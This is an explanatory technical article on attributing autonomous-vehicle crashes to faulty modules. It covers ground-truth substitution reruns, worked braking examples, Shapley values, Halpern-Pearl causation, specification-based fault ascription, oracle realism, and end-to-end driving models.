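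Researchers can check an attribution against the right answer when they already know the fault, which they rarely do with a new failure. The tool's perfect score on eight real bugs is weaker evidence than it looks, because seven of them were planning faults. A program that always output "planning" would have got those seven right, so only one real bug tested whether the tool can find a fault in another module.

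The evidence for the other modules therefore comes mainly from the inserted faults, which suit the method very well. If a tester puts a wrong distance into perception's output, the ideal perception output overwrites exactly that error, so the car should pass the scenario again if it passes without the fault. The test is still useful because it could have revealed that ideal outputs cause new crashes or that reruns vary too much to compare. It provides little evidence about crashes in which a detector is slightly wrong about several objects, or in which perception and planning both contribute. Wan and colleagues tried to keep the inserted errors small but acknowledge that their choice of faults may be subjective.

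The benchmark's correct answers for the six bugs from Apollo's code changes also depend on the developers, because it treats the module they repaired as the faulty one. That will usually be right, but the best repair is sometimes in a different module from the cause.

A later benchmark suggests that inserted faults can be easier to find than real ones. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected 63 inserted faults and nine real bugs in Apollo. They kept a case only if the latest version of Apollo passed the scenario and the faulty version failed it, and they ran each case at least three times. In one experiment, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, searched the correct module for the faulty class (a unit of code). Its top suggestion was right for 57 per cent of the inserted faults but for only one of the nine real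 bugs. Zheng and colleagues' own tool did no worse on the real bugs, and was right for 46 per cent of the inserted faults and five of the nine real bugs. Nine bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the coding agent's results are a good reason not to assume that a tool that finds inserted faults will also find real ones.

### What followed

Several research groups have worked on the same problem, mostly with other methods. *ACAV* (2024), which appeared in the same month as the delta test, describes a tool that looks for the cause in a recording of the accident. On 1,206 recordings from versions of Apollo with inserted faults, it correctly identified the causal events in 96 per cent of the accidents caused by prediction errors and 86 per cent of those caused by planning errors. In *ROCAS* (2024), Feng, Ye and colleagues also used reruns, but changed both the scenario and the driving system.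 According to Shaw and colleagues, the *ROCAS* method compares the runs to find the module whose output first deviates from a reference run.

Wang and colleagues reversed the procedure in 2025. The tester chooses a module, and their tool, MoDitector, searches for scenarios in which that module's errors cause a failure. An ordinary falsifier may keep returning failures of the least robust module, so testers can use MoDitector to find weaknesses in the others.

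HINT, a July 2026 tool by Zheng and colleagues, needs no reruns. It uses large language models to examine the recording of a failed run, propose modules that might be at fault and check each proposal against the recorded messages. The models then compare the suspected module's documentation with its code to find the bug. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs, and for seven of them the faulty class was among its top five suggestions. Its mistakes mostly involved neighbouring modules, often when an earlier module's fault first appeared in the behaviour of planning or control.

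## What may be concluded when the crash disappears, and when it does not?

A rerun with a true object list can end in two ways, and neither is enough to settle which module was at fault. If the crash disappears, perception's errors were a but-for cause, but the planner's behaviour may have been one too. If the crash persists, correcting perception alone would not have prevented it, but perception may still have been bad enough to cause a crash with a better planner. To tell these possibilities apart, a tester also has to change the planner, once with real perception and once with true perception:

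| | Original planner | Alternative planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Real perception** | The failed scenario | Planner swap |
| **True perception** | Ground-truth replay of perception | Both swaps |

Wan and colleagues have no ideal planner to substitute, so their tool covers only the left-hand column. The alternative planner in the right-hand column merely behaves differently from the original and is not ground truth either. If it avoids the crash, the original planner's behaviour was a but-for cause. Whether that behaviour was also a fault depends on what the planner was required to be able to do.

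### Case A: either swap prevents the crash

Suppose that the ego vehicle drives at 15 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle, which is visible from 80 metres away. The car begins to brake 0.5 seconds after the vehicle appears in the object list. If it brakes at a constant a metres per second squared, the distance it needs from detection to standstill is

d = 15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2a)

In case A, perception doesn't detect the vehicle until it is 40 metres away, and the planner brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The car needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres, which is 5 metres too many. An alternative planner that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs only 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. The four runs end as follows:

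| | Original planner (needs 45 m) | Alternative planner (needs 26.25 m) |
|---|---|---|
| **Real perception (detects at 40 m)** | Crash at 5.5 m/s | Stops 13.75 m short |
| **True perception (detects at 80 m)** | Stops 35 m short | Stops 53.75 m short |

Correcting either the late detection or the gentle braking averts the crash, so both were but-for causes. A tester who replays the scenario with only perception corrected sees just the left-hand column and blames perception. Wan and colleagues' tool would also attribute the crash to perception, because planning passes the scenario when it has correct information.

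The verdict that perception caused the crash is true but incomplete, because the planner also has a fault. Once the developers repair perception, the scenario passes and nobody has a reason to look at the planner. But the car will still crash when a stopped vehicle comes into view only 40 metres ahead, for example around a bend, where even perfect perception could not detect it earlier.

### Case B: neither swap prevents the crash

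In case B, perception detects the vehicle only at 20 metres. The planner again brakes at 3 metres per second squared and ignores objects more than 30 metres away. The alternative planner brakes at 6 metres per second squared and has no distance limit.

| | Original planner | Alternative planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Real perception (detects at 20 m)** | Crash at 12.2 m/s | Crash at 8.7 m/s |
| **True perception (detects at 80 m)** | Crash at 9.5 m/s | Stops 53.75 m short |

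With ground-truth perception, the original planner still doesn't react until the vehicle is 30 metres away, and it needs 45 metres. With the real perception system, the alternative planner has 20 metres and needs 26.25. Only the two swaps together prevent the crash. The crash is overdetermined because either fault is enough to cause it, so fixing only one doesn't prevent it.

Wan and colleagues' tool would attribute this crash to planning after one rerun, without examining perception. The perception fault will probably be found later, however. If the developers install the alternative planner and rerun the scenario, it still fails, and a second analysis would attribute the failure to perception. A team that reruns every failed scenario after a repair will therefore find both faults in case B, whereas in case A the same routine ends after the first repair.

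With ground-truth perception, the car still crashes, but its speed at impact falls from 12.2 to 9.5 metres per second, which removes about 40 per cent of its kinetic energy. A tester who records only "crash" or "no crash" would conclude that perception made no difference.

### Reading the results together

The failed scenario is a crash by definition, so the other three runs determine the conclusion:

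| True perception only | Alternative planner only | Both | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Crash | Safe | Perception was a but-for cause, and this change of planner would not have helped |
| Crash | Safe | Safe | Planning was a but-for cause, and perfect perception would not have helped |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Both were but-for causes (case A) |
| Crash | Crash | Safe | Either module's behaviour was enough for a crash (case B) |
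| Crash | Crash | Crash | The crash was unavoidable, another module caused it, or the alternative planner is inadequate too |

Replay of perception supplies only the first column. "Safe" in that column fits two of these rows and "crash" fits three.

In three other possible patterns, at least one swap averts the crash on its own, but the two together do not. For example, the alternative planner might work only with the real perception module's errors, or it might brake so early that it creates a different hazard. In any of these patterns, the tester should find out what happened in the run with both swaps before attributing the crash to either module.

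The table also grows quickly. With five modules, each either real or replaced, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

### Shapley values give the same answer in both cases

The results of all these runs can be reduced to one percentage per module, commonly with the Shapley value, a game-theory measure that divides a joint result among participants according to their average contribution. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) cites a method by Baier and colleagues that applies power indices, the family of measures that includes the Shapley value, to responsibility in software.

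Let v(S) be 1 if replacing the modules in the set S averts the crash, and 0 if it doesn't. With two modules, perception's share is

φ(perception) = ½ [v(perception) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(planning)]

The first bracket is what perception adds when the tester replaces it before planning, and the second is what it adds when the tester replaces it afterwards. The results are:

- Case A: φ(perception) = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½
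- Case B: φ(perception) = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½

Perception and planning each get a 50 per cent share in both cases, so a developer who sees only the shares can't tell whether the car needs one repair or both. Measuring the reduction in impact speed instead of pass or fail hardly helps. The shares stay equal in case A and become 47 per cent for perception and 53 per cent for planning in case B.

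An interaction term recovers the difference:

I = v(both) − v(perception) − v(planning) + v(none)

It is −1 in case A, where either swap alone prevents the crash, and +1 in case B, where preventing the crash takes both swaps. With only two modules, though, reporting the four runs is simpler.

### How theories of causation treat two sufficient faults

In case B, neither perception nor planning is a but-for cause of the crash, even though it would not have happened if both had worked properly. Philosophers and lawyers have long known about this problem. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate it with two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In one version, the forest burns down only if both drop a match, as in case A, while in the other, either match is enough, as in case B.

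Halpern and Pearl solve this by applying the but-for test under altered circumstances, provided that the alteration doesn't interfere with the process that actually led to the outcome. To test one match, they suppose that the other arsonist never dropped his. The fire then depends on the remaining match, so that match is a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) starts from the related idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Either approach identifies both faults in case B as causes. But each match is a cause in both versions of the story, so these definitions don't separate case B from case A any better than Shapley values do.

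Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter test. An event, or a combination of events, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if the event had been different and some set of other facts (possibly none) had stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

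The change is in the second condition, which still lets a tester hold other facts at their actual values but no longer lets the tester alter them. The tester therefore cannot assume that the other arsonist's match was absent. Each match is still a cause when the fire needs both, but when either is enough, the cause is the two matches together and each is only part of it. Case A therefore has two causes and case B has one cause with two parts. This fits the repairs needed, since either repair is enough in case A but case B needs both.

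### Which fault got there first?

The comparison with the arsonists leaves out that the planner's 30-metre limit never took effect in case B's failed scenario, because the object list did not contain the stopped vehicle until it was 20 metres away. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes this pattern as preemption, in which two routes could each have led to the outcome but only one operated.

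In Halpern's example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although most people would say that she broke the bottle. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock still had not hit, the bottle would be intact, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because we cannot make the outcome depend on it by holding any actual fact fixed.

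In case B, the late detection corresponds to Suzy's throw and the 30-metre limit to Billy's. In the failed scenario, the planner never dropped the stopped vehicle from its list. If we hold that fact fixed and supply true perception, the car reacts at 80 metres, needs 45 to stop, and avoids the crash. The late detection is therefore a cause by itself. The 30-metre limit is not part of any cause. Neither is the gentle braking, because harder braking from 20 metres would also have ended in a crash.

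So Halpern's definition, applied to this more detailed description, attributes the crash to perception, while elimination attributes it to planning. Elimination shows that planning would have failed even with perfect information, whereas Halpern's definition identifies what produced this particular crash. An accident investigator may care mostly about what produced the crash, but a developer who left the 30-metre limit in place because it was "not a cause" would be making a serious mistake.

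The verdict also depends on whether the model includes the event of the planner discarding objects. Without that event, case B looks like the forest fire, and both faults are parts of one cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements of causation are subjective in this sense. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, because people can then debate which model represents the situation better. For a driving system, that means deciding which of the thousands of internal events belong in the model.

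### Replacing faulty behaviour with specified behaviour

Another line of research starts from the specifications of the components. Gössler and Stefani (2020), in *Causality Analysis and Fault Ascription in Component-Based Systems*, define fault ascription as identifying the components whose faulty behaviour caused a system to fail. Gössler and Le Métayer (2015), in *A General Framework for Blaming in Component-Based Systems*, use the record of a single failed run to ask what would have happened if a component had followed its specification. Their method therefore needs neither ground truth nor a working copy of the software.

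Gössler and Aştefănoaei adapted this approach to systems in which timing matters. Simplified, their method is:

1. Choose one or more components to examine together, such as all those from one supplier.
2. Keep each chosen component's record up to the point where it broke its specification, and delete the rest.
3. Delete from the other components' records whatever could not have happened after this correction.
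4. Continue the records in every way that the specifications allow. If what remains of an unchosen component's record already contains a fault, leave it as it is.
5. If the system meets its requirement in every continuation, the faults of the chosen components caused the failure.

The third step prevents contradictions. In Gössler and Aştefănoaei's example of three programs that share a resource, correcting the program that started early delays its start by one time unit. But the resource's record still includes the early access, and no real run could have produced both records. A simulator avoids this problem because it recomputes everything after the swap. Without one, it is hard to work out how far a fault's effects reach. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) mentions a counterexample in which an earlier method by Gössler and colleagues missed some causes because it did not fully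 capture one component's effect on another.

Suppose that in case B the specifications require perception to report the vehicle at 80 metres and the planner to brake at 6 metres per second squared for any vehicle in the object list. If we correct perception, the planner's input changes from 80 metres onwards, so we replace the rest of the planner's record with the behaviour its specification requires. The specified planner has no 30-metre limit, so the car stops, and perception's fault caused the crash. If we correct only the planner, perception still doesn't report the vehicle until 20 metres and the car still crashes, so planning's fault did not cause it.

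This is the opposite of the verdict by elimination because the two methods imagine the run with different planners. A rerun uses the actual planner, including its limit, whereas fault ascription uses the specified planner, the one its supplier should have delivered. In a dispute about liability, the specified planner seems fairer, since the supplier of a bad detector should not escape blame just because somebody else's software contained a fault that had not yet taken effect. For debugging, the actual planner is more useful, because repairing perception alone would not have stopped the car.

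It therefore matters how the alternative run is constructed. Gössler and Stefani criticise most of the literature for justifying this choice with toy examples, and instead set out formal properties that any construction method should have.

Fault ascription also assumes that the system can violate its requirement only if some component violates its specification. This assumption might not hold in Case A. If the specifications permitted detection at 40 metres and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car would crash even though every component met its specification, and there would be no fault to ascribe.

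### Are crashes with two causes rare enough to ignore?

These complications would matter little if almost every crash had a single cause. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their tool relies on this assumption, and they defend it with a calculation. They cite Waymo's cars as driving up to 18,000 miles without a disengagement, in which automated driving ends and a human takes over. They infer that the probability of triggering a particular bug in any one mile is less than 1 in 18,000. For two independent bugs that lead to the same violation, they multiply the two probabilities and get 1 in 18,000², or 1 in 324 million.

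Wan and colleagues' figure is the probability that a randomly chosen mile contains a violation with two causes. But a tester already has a failed scenario and needs to know what share of failures has two causes. Even on their assumptions, that share is about 1 in 18,000, because one bug has already been triggered and only the other is still unlikely.

The figure of 18,000 miles also leaves out errors that had no consequences. In case A, a late detection would not lead to a disengagement if the planner braked hard enough, so late detections could be far more common than one in 18,000 miles. The planner's weaknesses in the two cases, its gentle braking and its 30-metre limit, are in the software on every mile but matter only in some situations.

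Two faults in the same scenario are also not necessarily independent. Heavy rain can both delay detection and make the road too slippery for a planner that assumes a dry road. If a second fault occurred in one in ten of the situations that trigger the first, the joint probability would be 1 in 180,000 per mile, 1,800 times Wan and colleagues' figure.

A falsifier searches for the lowest safety margin rather than sampling miles at random. If a driving system tolerates most single errors, the lowest margins will tend to be in scenarios where several things go wrong at once. In case A, the car crashes only if late detection and gentle braking coincide, so every crash of this kind that the falsifier returns has two but-for causes, however rare that coincidence is in ordinary traffic.

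Counts by Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in several modules are common in practice. They ran two falsifiers, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, on the driving system Pylot for six hours each, and checked which modules had made errors in the failures that the falsifiers returned:

| Modules in error | AVFuzzer | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction only | 17 | 57 |
| Planning only | 23 | 9 |
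| Control only | 2 | 3 |
| Not exactly one module | 47 | 190 |
| **Total** | **98** | **265** |

In 48 per cent of AVFuzzer's failures and 72 per cent of BehAVExplor's, either no module or more than one was in error. Wang and colleagues write that several modules had typically made errors before these collisions.

However, a module can make an error without causing the failure, and the criteria for an error in Wang and colleagues' main experiments are strict. Prediction counts as wrong if any predicted position is off by more than 0.1 metres, with errors about distant objects weighted less. Errors of that size rarely caused harm in their noise experiments. Many of the errors behind the figures of 47 and 190 may therefore have been harmless, and Wang and colleagues expect that correcting a single module would prevent some of these failures.

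The same criteria can also miss a joint cause, because they cover only the last half second before the collision. In case A, perception detects the stopped vehicle about 3.7 seconds before impact. By the last half second, the object list is correct but the planned trajectory still runs into the vehicle, so this crash would probably count as "planning only".

The counts are thus a poor estimate of how many crashes have two causes, but they are hard to reconcile with a figure of 1 in 18,000. Wan and colleagues' benchmark can't show how common such crashes are, since each of its cases contains one known fault. A better test would be to run the swaps, separately and together, on failures like these 363.

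## What can be substituted, and how perfect should it be?

To swap out "perception", the tester can correct the detections and run the real tracker on them, replace the finished tracks, or change a single value such as one car's velocity. The more the tester replaces, the harder it is to tell from the result where the error was.

### Where ground truth can enter

Some tools offer several insertion points. Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2021), in *Pylot*, describe a driving system that includes "perfect" versions of many components. Its planner can combine real results from some components with ground truth for others. MathWorks' *Ideal Ground Truth Sensor*, a block for building driving simulations, outputs ground truth either as detections or as tracks. The main options are as follows:

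| Ground truth for | What the swap removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | Missed objects, phantom objects, wrong positions and sizes | The tracker, with its own errors in identity and velocity |
| Tracks | All errors in the object list | Prediction, planning, control, localization |
| Velocities only | Wrong speeds and directions | Missed objects and wrong positions |
| Predicted paths | Prediction errors, and perception errors that reach planning through prediction | Planning, control, localization |
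| Localization | Errors in the ego vehicle's own position | Errors about other road users |
| Control | Late or inaccurate braking and steering | The planned trajectory |

The LGSVL simulator, which Wan and colleagues used, sends Apollo finished object tracks. According to *Modular Testing*, a documentation page for this feature, each entry contains the object's identity, position, size, velocity, acceleration and time since first detection. Substituting these tracks bypasses both detection and tracking, so it can't show which of them failed.

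*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped car, and its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections. Fourteen consecutive misses lead to a crash. If a tester restores only the seventh detection, the longest run of misses is seven, so the tracker never drops the stopped car. A tracker that kept objects for longer would have the same effect. The misses and the tracker's limit were therefore both but-for causes of the crash, but swapping complete tracks would hide this.

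Swapping one module can also create an error that the original run did not have. Suppose a parked car is 1 metre to the right of the ego vehicle, and localization places the ego vehicle 0.5 metres too far left. Real perception measures the gap directly, then uses the wrong ego position to convert the parked car's position to map coordinates. Both positions are therefore shifted by the same amount, and planning still computes a gap of 1 metre. LGSVL instead supplies the parked car's true map coordinates. Planning compares them with the wrong ego position and computes a gap of 1.5 metres. To avoid this, the tester can correct localization as well, or calculate the parked car's map position from its true offset from the ego vehicle and the estimated ego position.

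Substituting ideal control can also remove the car's physical limits. In Wan and colleagues' version, the simulator moves the car directly along the planned trajectory, regardless of what its brakes and tyres allow. If the plan requires braking at 12 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second, the simulated car stops in about 9.4 metres. A real car that manages 8 metres per second squared needs about 14.1. With an obstacle 12 metres ahead, ideal control prevents the crash, so the method attributes the failure to control, although the fault lies in a plan the car could not physically follow. A fairer substitute would follow the trajectory only as closely as the car physically can.

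### Narrowing a verdict of "perception"

When a complete object list prevents the crash, the tester can rerun the simulation with smaller corrections. Each rerun restores one kind of information and leaves the other errors in place.

Imagine that the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car while a van passes it in the next lane at 10 metres per second. The tracker confuses the two and assigns the stationary car's detections to the van's track. The object list now gives the stationary car a speed of 10 metres per second, so planning brakes too late. The reruns might turn out like this:

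| What the tester corrects | Result |
|---|---|
| Missed objects only | Crash |
| Positions and sizes only | Crash |
| Velocities only | Safe |
| Track identities only, with the tracker recomputing the velocities | Safe |

The confusion of identities produced the wrong velocity, which misled planning. Developers should therefore examine how the tracker matches detections to tracks, as a better detector would probably not help.

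*Grid or Nodes?* (2026) describes a test outside driving in which only velocity was replaced with its true value. A tracker follows simulated blocks that move out of sight, estimating where they are from their last known position and velocity. Giving it the true velocity at the last sighting raised its score by about 3.5 points, to 97.8 per cent. The remaining errors arose later, for example when the tracker matched a different block to the track.

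Phantom objects are worth testing in a separate rerun. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tests the planner PDM-Closed on 1,440 moments from recorded traffic, giving it either the reference tracks or the tracks that one of two detectors would have reported. Replacing the reference tracks with a detector's changed the planner's safety score at 45 of these moments. When the phantom objects were left out, so that a detector could only remove tracks, the score changed at 6. Phantoms therefore affected the score far more often than missed objects did in this test, but every phantom was given a speed of zero, and a stationary obstacle may disturb a planner more than a moving one. The test was also open-loop, so the effects of missed objects could not build up over time.

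The same experiment used a new copy of the planner for each set of tracks, because PDM-Closed retains information from earlier frames. If a tester switches to ground truth halfway through a run, the planner may still be using information from before the switch, and the crash may persist for that reason.

Testers can also start from ground truth and add errors. TIER IV's *Configuring Perception Topics* documents a simulator for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Testers can set the probability that an object is missing from the list, the size of random position errors, and a delay. If the scenario is safe with ground truth but fails again with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the delay alone is enough to cause a crash. Removing an error from the original run instead tests whether the crash would have happened without it.

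Random errors, however, may not resemble those in the failed run. Wong, Zhang and colleagues, then at Uber, trained a model to imitate the errors of a real perception and prediction system, using pairs of ground truth and the system's outputs. The imitated errors should be more realistic than random ones, but they are still not the errors that preceded the crash.

### When the oracle knows too much

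The source of the correct values, often called an oracle, may list objects that no sensor on the car could detect. LGSVL's oracle includes every vehicle and pedestrian within a set distance, 100 metres in the documented configuration, and the documentation mentions no check for whether something blocks the view. In TIER IV's simulator, a setting called "isClairvoyant" determines whether such objects are included. When it is off, which is the default, the list contains only objects hit by a ray from the simulated lidar.

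An oracle can also be too fast. TIER IV warns that perception results taken directly from the simulator arrive "unrealistically fast", and offers the delay setting partly for this reason. Gog and colleagues measured how quickly correct results become outdated. They compared the output of a perfect pedestrian detector, on a car driving at 20 metres per second, with the scene a moment later. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the pedestrian's new box by at least half. A delay of 35 milliseconds halved the detector's average score. This measure is strict because a pedestrian's box is narrow, so a small shift greatly reduces the overlap. The same delay lets the car travel only 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 metres further before it brakes, which would change the outcome of few crashes. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 6 metres.

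A more realistic oracle lists only what is visible, and lists it late. A tester could build one as follows:

1. List the road users within the sensors' range and field of view.
2. Remove those without a clear line of sight to any sensor.
3. Restore those that were visible a moment ago, for as long as a good tracker would retain them.
4. Hold the list back for as long as the real perception module takes to produce one.

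The third step is easy to forget. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van for half a second, a real tracker may keep her in its object list, but an oracle without memory drops her immediately. The "perfect" list would then be worse than the real one.

One of Gog and colleagues' test scenarios shows how the choice of oracle can change the verdict. A pedestrian crosses the road illegally, and a truck hides her until the ego vehicle is 20 metres away. Suppose that the car drives at 15 metres per second, reacts 0.5 seconds after she appears in the object list and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so that it needs 26.25 metres to stop. Real perception reports her at 17 metres. The visible-only oracle has a delay of 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 1.5 metres:

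| Object list | Pedestrian listed at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | 17 m | Hits her at 10.5 m/s |
| All-seeing oracle without delay | 80 m | Stops 53.75 m short |
| Visible-only oracle with delay | 18.5 m | Hits her at 9.6 m/s |

The pedestrian was behind a truck for most of those 80 metres. With the visible-only oracle the crash persists, so better perception software with the same sensors would not have prevented it. The all-seeing oracle averts the crash because it reports her even behind the truck, so a tester relying on it would wrongly blame perception. Real perception did report her a little late, which made the impact slightly harder.

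At 12 metres per second, the car would have stopped 80 centimetres short with the visible-only oracle. Whether the planner should have slowed down before passing the truck depends on its requirements for hidden pedestrians. If the tester also replaces prediction, the same visibility limits must apply to the replacement, because a predicted path for a hidden pedestrian would reveal her to the planner.

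"Visible" needs a threshold. A single lidar ray that hits a pedestrian's shoulder satisfies TIER IV's default rule, but no detector could recognise a person from one point. For a planner that drives with ground truth in CARLA, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) instead removes road users that the cameras cannot show, taking into account their size, the weather and the time of day. If a verdict changes between a strict and a generous threshold, the tester should report both results.

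Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that hidden objects rarely decide the outcome of an ordinary simulated drive. The restricted planner scored 96.8 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, compared with 97.0 for the original. Both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, which has longer routes. Nguyen and colleagues also made the restricted planner more cautious, for example at night and in heavy rain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden objects. These objects may matter more in the drives a falsifier returns, which aren't ordinary, because a pedestrian who appears from behind a truck at the last moment reduces the margin very effectively.

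### "True" predictions can become false

Ground truth for prediction concerns the future, which can change when the ego vehicle drives differently. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem because the paths in their scenarios stay the same whatever the ego vehicle does.

This no longer works when other road users react. Suppose a car joins the road at 10 metres per second, just ahead of the ego vehicle. In the failed run, the ego vehicle keeps its speed, so the other driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared to let it pass and covers 16 metres in the next two seconds. In the rerun, corrected perception makes the ego vehicle slow down early. The other driver now has a gap, accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and covers 22 metres. If the tester uses the path from the failed run as the "true" prediction, that prediction is wrong by 6 metres after two seconds, which is far more than the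 strongest prediction noise in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

A tester could record the new paths, use them as predictions in another rerun, and repeat until the predictions match what happens. But each new set of predictions may change the ego vehicle's plan, and with it the other driver's response, so the process may not converge.

Another option is to make the road users follow the driving system's predictions. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware dummy perception publisher*, a tool that creates artificial objects for tests, has a mode in which an object moves in a straight line for a set time and then follows the path the driving system has predicted for it. This may be convenient for testing a planner, but it is unsuitable for attribution. If the original crash happened because a car did something unexpected, the car no longer does it in the rerun, so the rerun tests a different scenario.

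Even when other vehicles follow fixed paths, an oracle can be too good. If a scenario's script makes the car ahead brake hard in three seconds, ideal prediction gives the planner this information now, and an ego vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second can begin to slow down 60 metres before the brake lights come on. If correcting perception alone does not avert the crash, Wan and colleagues' tool would attribute it to prediction, even though no predictor could have predicted the braking. A fairer oracle would extrapolate from each object's true position, velocity and acceleration at the time, and leave out manoeuvres that have not begun. The crash would then be attributed to prediction only if there were already signs of the manoeuvre.

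### Replacing one real component with another

The replacement does not have to be perfect. Gog and colleagues designed Pylot so that researchers can swap one object detector or tracker for another. For example, the tracker SORT is fast but inaccurate when objects disappear behind others, while DeepSORT also compares how objects look and takes longer. If a crash no longer happens with DeepSORT, the developers know that a tracker they could install would have prevented it, but not whether SORT had a bug or the trackers' different running times made the difference. If the crash still happens, both trackers may have the same weakness.

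*Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a substitute that lies between a real component and an oracle. The paper reran crashes to attribute them to sensor fusion, the component of the driver-assistance system Openpilot that combines the results of several sensors. It appeared more than two years before Wan and colleagues' tool.

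Openpilot's camera and radar each report the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Except at low speed close to another vehicle, the default fusion method ignores any vehicle unless the camera reports it with more than 50 per cent confidence. In one crash, a cyclist moved into the lane 2.9 metres ahead. The radar reported a distance of 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was too low, so the fusion method reported nothing and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

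Zhong and colleagues searched for crashes in CARLA, favouring scenarios where the fused result was wrong although at least one sensor was right. They then reran each crash, changing only the fusion method. The replacement, "best-sensor fusion", uses ground truth only to select the more accurate sensor at each moment. If the crash disappeared, they counted it as a fusion error, and otherwise they discarded it. To check the reruns, they repeated 100 crashes and 100 safe runs without changes, and all 200 ended as before.

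This oracle is deliberately limited to choosing among the sensors' reports. If neither the camera nor the radar detects the cyclist, best-sensor fusion has no correct report to select, and the crash still happens. A complete object list would prevent that crash too, so the tester could not tell poor sensor data from poor fusion.

However, when best-sensor fusion averts a crash, this shows only that one sensor had good enough data. A fusion method without access to ground truth might have had no way of knowing which sensor to trust. Zhong and colleagues partly answered this objection with an improved method that uses no ground truth. It makes better use of the radar and keeps track of vehicles that are moving towards the car's lane. They applied it in the last 2.5 seconds before each crash:

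| Road | Original fusion method | Distinct fusion errors | Avoided by the improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight local road | Openpilot's default | 52 | 43 |
| Straight local road | MathWorks method | 26 | 14 |
| Curved highway | Openpilot's default | 78 | 67 |
| Curved highway | MathWorks method | 26 | 13 |

In total, the improved method avoided 137 of 182 crashes, or 75 per cent. The case that fusion was at fault in these is convincing, because a method that could run on a real car avoided them. The cause of the other 45 remains uncertain. Zhong and colleagues designed the method after studying such crashes and tested it only on scenarios that had already failed, so the figures don't show whether it would cause new problems, such as braking for vehicles that stay in their own lane.

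### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model may have no object list to correct. Shaw and colleagues write that debugging such a model is largely like analyzing any other neural network. A tester can still change the model's input and, in some models, insert information about objects.

The simplest substitution is to replace the sensor input. If a model crashes at night in heavy rain, the tester can rerun the scenario with images of the same road in clear daylight, while keeping the road surface just as slippery. If the crash disappears, the poor images were a but-for cause, but this doesn't show which part of the model failed to handle them.

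TransFuser v6, Nguyen and colleagues' end-to-end model, has a possible insertion point further inside. A small learned module converts radar data into information about individual objects, which goes directly to the part of the model that plans. A tester could replace this information with ground truth. But the planning part also receives a combined representation of the camera and lidar data. If the camera and lidar missed a pedestrian, she would appear in only one of the two inputs, and the model might plan from either. It was also trained on imperfect radar objects, so it may not respond sensibly to perfect ones. If the car still crashed, it would be hard to tell whether the model plans badly or did not use the correction.

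Researchers more often compare the whole model with a planner that receives ground truth. Nguyen and colleagues report the following scores, using a camera-only version of their model for NAVSIM v2:

| Benchmark | End-to-end model | Planner with ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Bench2Drive, routes without a violation | 86.8% | 96.6% |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 62 | 73 |
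| Town13, a town not used in training | 4.0 | 58.5 |
| NAVSIM v2, based on real recordings | 31.4 | 51.3 |

The comparison replaces both the perception and the planning, so these gaps can't be attributed to imperfect perception alone. If the model crashes and the planner with ground truth does not, the tester learns that a driver with that information could have avoided the crash.

Other experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show how much of the gap can have other causes. An earlier version of their model learned to drive by imitating a planner that reacted to hidden road users. When they trained it on the restricted planner's driving instead, its score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1 with the same sensors and network. Including Town13 in the training data raised the later model's score there from 4.0 to 14.7. They attribute much of the remaining gap to imitation learning, in which small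 errors accumulate and the model never learns to recover after leaving its route.

Nguyen and colleagues also observed failures in clear weather and light traffic, where the scene was easy to perceive. The model receives navigation points to steer towards, and when the next point was in an adjacent lane, it sometimes steered straight for it and ignored the vehicles in between. A planner with ground truth might well have avoided those crashes, but it would have been a mistake to blame perception for them. The researchers reduced the problem by changing how the model uses the navigation points and by giving it three instead of one.

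## When is the planner at fault for not coping with imperfect perception?

There is no ideal planner to substitute, so Wan and colleagues do not blame the planner if it avoids the crash when given perfect input, even though it never gets perfect input on a real road.

### Stand-ins for an ideal planner

Wang and colleagues substituted immediate braking, which they consider the safest of the many possible trajectories. They reran the crashes that MoDitector had attributed to planning or control, and made the car brake from the module's first error in the last half second before impact. Braking prevented every crash, an average of 71.7 attributed to planning and 14.3 to control over three repeats.

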